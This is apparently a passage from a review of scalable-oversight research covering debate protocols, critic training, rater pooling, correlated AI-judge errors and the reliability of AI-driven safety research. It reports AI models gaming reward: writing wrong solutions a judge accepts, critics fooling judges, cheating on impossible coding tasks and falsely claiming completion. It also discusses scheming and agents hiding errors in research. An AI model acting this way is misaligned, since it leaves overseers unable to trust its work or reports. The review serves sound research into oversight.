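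Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. An honest debater can use a mathematical test to prove that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. In the physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments looked much the same.

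A debater can build a misleading argument by picking a claim that would support the wrong answer but has about a 50% chance of being true, then doing the same for the steps beneath it. The judge sees a long argument whose steps mostly hold up and an opponent who insists that it contains an error somewhere. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 20 random steps finds the flaw only 2% of the time. The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step.

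*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then has to pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate repeats these steps on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

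The estimator can therefore defeat a flawed argument without finding the flaw. In the RSA example, it could give both of the dishonest debater's claims low enough probabilities to defeat the argument, and the prover could win only by showing that one of those probabilities was too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation.

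But correct arguments can also lose. Suppose a proof has 100 independent steps and needs all of them. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 90% chance, but at 99% per step it has only a 37% chance. The outcome therefore depends on a difference too small for anyone to judge reliably. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if it can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. In a rater's terms, the protocol protects F but worsens H.

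An earlier version of the paper defined the stability condition incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this. UK AISI lists testing the protocol with human participants among its open research questions.

The proof also treats people's answers to the final, simple questions as correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption for conversations between a person and one model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If a false claim passes each round of checking 30% of the time, it passes five independent rounds about 0.2% of the time. But if the same convincing error fools the person in every round, the claim still passes all five 30% of the time.

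### Training models to be checkable

A developer can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a prover-verifier game. According to Elasky and colleagues, the game repeatedly trained a model to write solutions that a small verifier model could evaluate. The training aimed for readable reasoning rather than true conclusions. Readable reasoning should help raters when it exposes a wrong step, but it could also remove a warning sign, since Palod's participants were somewhat right to distrust reasoning traces they found unhelpful.

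In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a related method at Google DeepMind. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw the model's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward, r, was the share of favorable votes. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong and received a reward of 1 − r. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

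Without the critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without the critic, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

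The critic soon learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments its critiques became longer and longer, and it won almost every time, even though many of the solutions must have been correct. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers add such limits. They cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which trained critics misled the judge with spurious objections.

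Because the judge was a model, the experiment doesn't show that people would find the resulting errors easier to spot. A 150-word limit counters a judge's bias toward long answers, but human raters may have weaknesses that no simple limit removes.

### Changing how people rate

Developers could also change the rating process. In its research agenda, UK AISI asks whether raters do better with more time, with a chance to discuss answers, or with help from weaker AI systems, and whether developers should pool raters' verdicts or weight them by confidence. There is some evidence on most of these questions, but little of it comes from actual training.

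A rater who takes 15 minutes per answer instead of three gives a fifth as many verdicts in the same time. The number of verdicts a developer needs to detect a given difference in accuracy between two models is roughly proportional to 1/(H − F)², where H and F are the rates at which raters approve correct and wrong answers. If the extra time raised H − F from 20 to 45 percentage points, the developer would need about a fifth as many verdicts, so both methods would take about the same total rating time. If raters approve wrong answers more often than correct ones, as they did on Kim's hardest questions, collecting more quick verdicts only makes the developer surer of the wrong conclusion. UK AISI suggests that raters may use their time best by deciding quickly on both very easy and very hard cases, and asks whether they can learn to do so.

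Pooling verdicts helps when raters make different mistakes. If 15 independent raters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 79% of the time. But if each is 60% likely to prefer a plausible wrong answer, the majority will prefer it just as often. In Carro's data, small groups voting after a debate were right 62.5% of the time with simple votes and 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence, only 1 to 4 points better than individual judges.

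Pooling AI judges may help even less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On one benchmark, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated that the correlation between judges' errors was 0.66 to 0.71 in panels of MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 in panels of Qwen3 models. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth about n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent judges, so seven judges with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent.

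*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 cases in which a grading model called Jev confidently disagreed with the reference label. The median verdict of three language models matched Jev's in 82 of them. Some of the labels may have been wrong, but a developer who treated four agreeing models as four independent opinions would be far too confident.

Weighting or filtering by confidence has worked better in experiments. Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts in which judges were at least 75% sure, which left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. In Carro's experiment, a threshold of 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 75% but kept only 28% of the verdicts. But Michael and colleagues found that only 88% of debate verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right. Filtering also removes the questions that raters find hardest, so the model gets no feedback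 on those and has to generalize from easier ones.

Discussion did not help Carro's participants, whose accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterward. In panels of seven copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of different models, they gave up a wrong answer more often (27.8% against 11.1%). This suggests that discussion is more useful among people who think differently, though Carro and colleagues did not test that with people.

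UK AISI also asks whether raters tend to ignore an AI assistant or follow it without question, and cites Bridgers and colleagues (2024) on combining human and AI ratings. Elasky's results suggest that before adding an assistant, a developer should measure whether it spots wrong answers better than the raters do, and whether raters still check answers after seeing its opinion.

### What machine checks leave to people

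When a program can check an answer, it no longer matters how persuasive the answer is. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. But someone still has to decide what to check. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that a sorting program works, and the model proves only that the program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that theorem, so the proof also has to show that the output contains the same items as the input. A rater who can't read the formal statement must rely on the model's description of it, which may be plausible but wrong.

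Tests leave larger gaps, because a program can pass all of them and still fail on other inputs. A model can also cheat. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites figures from developers' own reports on two models that newer ones have since replaced. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said in 29% of samples that it had finished.

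Even a correct answer with no wrong steps may not be what the developer wanted. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines shortcuts in solutions to science problems. For example, a model can solve an equation by bisection, repeatedly halving the range in which the answer must lie, when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. A tool that looked for wrong steps detected these shortcuts poorly, since only about 42% of the solutions it flagged had used one. AI judges also disagreed on how many of the same 300 solutions took shortcuts. Judges from Google and Anthropic each flagged about 26%, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

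Whether a shortcut matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who needs a number may be happy with bisection, but a developer who wants to teach analysis would be rewarding the wrong skill by accepting it. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about science. They cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign of AI's progress in mathematics, but note that judging an explanation or a new hypothesis often takes more than checking a final answer.

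### When nothing can check the answer

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, apply this problem to AI safety research itself. Developers hope to use AI agents to study how to make the next generation of AI safe. The agents' work would contribute to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents themselves are not scheming.

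They start from the claim that some important tasks in safety research have no clear standard of success, and that human judgment on these tasks is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they test substitutes, such as whether it is honest in an evaluation, and must judge how well the results predict its behavior elsewhere. They must also combine many uncertain findings into one estimate.

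Experts disagree on such tasks, as the researchers who scored proposals for TASTE did. But disagreement alone doesn't prove a systematic flaw, because independent errors would partly cancel. The argument depends on reviewers sharing the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the ether. The example shows that a whole field can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

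The next premise is that training agents on human approval will concentrate their errors where reviewers don't notice them. The mathematics of training supports this because errors that reviewers catch earn less reward than errors they miss. Wen's experiment also supports it, but mainly for models that could not find the right answer.

Bowkis and colleagues also say that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than similar human research. The concentration of errors alone doesn't imply this. Suppose that 20% of human findings are wrong, and that reviewers approve 30% of the wrong findings and 70% of the correct ones. About 10% of approved findings are then wrong. If reviewers approve 60% of wrong AI findings and the same 70% of correct ones, approved AI research has a higher error rate only if more than 11% of AI findings were wrong before review. An agent that made half as many mistakes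 as people would therefore have about the same error rate after review.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why AI errors could be harder to catch. Agents may make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is taking a test. Agents may also produce more work than reviewers can read carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow. These predictions are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure any of them.

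The point about correlated evidence has better support. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is about 5%. Confidence in the overall conclusion can therefore be far too high even if no study contains a visible mistake. The high correlations between AI judges' errors suggest that agents built from the same model could easily produce evidence with this flaw.

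The last premise is that safety research can't rely on trial and error. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the error. This argument is convincing for the decision to release a system that could do serious harm. It applies less to the work leading up to that decision, much of which researchers can test on weaker models at little risk. But they can't test in advance whether the results will hold for a much more capable system.

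If these premises hold, rewarding human approval won't produce reliable research on such questions. Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over, but confirming this would require a way to judge the harder tasks. Developers could also use methods such as debate to split a hard question into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions would still call for judgment, but splitting could help as long as they were easier than the original. Putting the answers back together is harder, because existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain findings that share assumptions.

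They propose to study the problem with questions only experts can answer, and with research finished too recently for a model to have learned about it. In another proposed experiment, one team would have an agent hide errors in research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. This would show which review methods catch the most errors, and could also show how often they raise false alarms. But errors that an agent hides on request may differ from those that training produces, which is probably why a method for detecting deliberately bad code failed on Wen's models.
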